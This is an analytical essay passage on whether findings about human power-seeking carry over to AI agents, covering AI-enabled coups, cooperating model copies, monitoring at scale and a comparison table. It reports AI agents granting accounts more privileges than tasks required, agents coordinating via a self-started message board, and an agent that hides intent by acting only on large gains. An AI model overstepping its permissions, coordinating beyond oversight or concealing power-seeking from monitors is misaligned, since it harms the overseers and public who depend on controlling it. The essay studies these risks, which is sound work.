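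A better objection is that the ruler has to trust the AI. In the discussion below *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter notes that a coup leader couldn't easily rely on people to keep the AI systems in check, because most people would oppose the coup. Someone who seizes power this way may therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not all plotters are cautious. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI system would find it easier to take over a dictatorship than a democracy, where it might face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

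Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, question a more familiar use of the technology, picking out opponents by mass surveillance. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, and arresting them would make enemies. They also describe how cameras failed to stop the Iranian protests of January 2026, which the regime survived through extreme violence. This is evidence against the power of surveillance, but it also shows how much the regime depended on men who were willing to shoot. Davidson and his co-authors fear automated forces that could do the shooting, and a ruler with such forces would be in less danger from the enemies that false alarms create.

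### Copies that don't need paying

Copies of a model could also support one another, perhaps without needing to be paid for their loyalty. The agents in the July incident worked on shared projects without payment. But they had similar problems to solve, and their training had rewarded collaboration, so the incident doesn't show that copies will always cooperate. Copies that work for competing customers may have opposite aims.

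Copies are also likely to make the same choice. Suppose each of ten human officers has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. All ten obey about 35% of the time (.9¹⁰), so a plotter usually faces at least one refusal. If ten copies of one model always decide alike, and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, all ten obey 90% of the time and all ten refuse the other 10%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they read different things and their answers vary by chance.

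A group of AI agents seeking power for itself would still need some human cooperation today, because people maintain the power stations and make the chips. That dependence would shrink as machines took over the work. It also protects people less than it seems to, because they can cooperate without knowing what they are helping with.

### Rare behaviour at scale

Most people never seriously try to gain power, and most AI models in tests pass up most of their chances to do so. Low rates are less reassuring for AI because a model can have far more opportunities than a person. If a model seeks power in 1% of tasks and customers give it a million tasks, it will seek power about 10,000 times.

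Most of those cases would be minor. In the system administration tests, power-seeking often meant giving an account more privileges than the job required, which a human administrator could undo. Most tasks also don't give an agent access to anything worth taking. If one case in 100 involved something valuable, and people failed to notice one in 100 of those in time, a million tasks would produce one serious case. (These two proportions are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

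This calculation could be too optimistic because it treats the cases as separate. For example, one agent started the message board in July, and about 1,200 used it. An agent that calculates might also ignore small gains and act only on large ones. Its behaviour on ordinary tasks would then be weak evidence of what it would do when a large gain was available.

A rate of 1% also means something different for people than for copies of a model. If 1% of a company's managers are ruthless, the company can try to find them and dismiss them. Removing individual copies wouldn't help if every copy of a model overreached in 1% of its tasks, and catching the cases would take constant monitoring. Over a million tasks, a monitor that was right 99% of the time would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 cases along with 9,900 innocent tasks, so half its alarms would be false. But developers can retrain the model and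 change all its copies together, which no employer can do with managers.

### Findings that depend on bodies and careers

Some human findings have no real counterpart in AI agents. Height probably helped Swedish executives partly because people see tall men as leaders, and gender affected who emerged as leader in the group simulations for a similar reason. A model has no height or gender, although a company could bring the bias back by giving its AI agent a man's name and a deep voice.

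Findings about long careers don't transfer to most current AI agents either. The AT&T managers took up to 16 years to rise, and a person can spend decades building alliances. An AI agent's run may last a few hours, and its developer may replace the model within months. However, an AI system doesn't age, so its supporters needn't worry about its health, and 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently.

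| Human finding | Main cause in people | Is the cause present in AI agents? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent people have somewhat more power | Better plans, within a narrow range of ability | Yes, and the range may be far wider | Direction carries over, size doesn't |
| Capable populations outcompete others | Shared knowledge and cooperation | Yes, but copies are less diverse | Probably carries over, for having power |
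| Wanting power is largely separate from intelligence | Evolved drives and upbringing | No, but training also shapes motives separately | Carries over |
| Many capable people don't seek power | Other pleasures, fear of punishment | Mostly not | Doesn't carry over unless training replaces the cause |
| Selfish people gain no extra power | Colleagues remember and stop helping | Partly | Uncertain |
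| Whoever does the selecting shapes who rises | Promotion by imperfect judges | Yes, with more testing and no need to apply | Carries over strongly |
| Rulers must keep supporters loyal | Supporters are essential and can defect | Less so as machines replace people | Weakens with automation |
| Serious attempts to gain power are rare | Few people have both the motive and the chance | Low rates, but vastly more opportunities | Rate may carry over, reassurance doesn't |
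| Height, gender and long careers matter | Bodies, stereotypes and decades of work | No, unless designers imitate them | Doesn't carry over |
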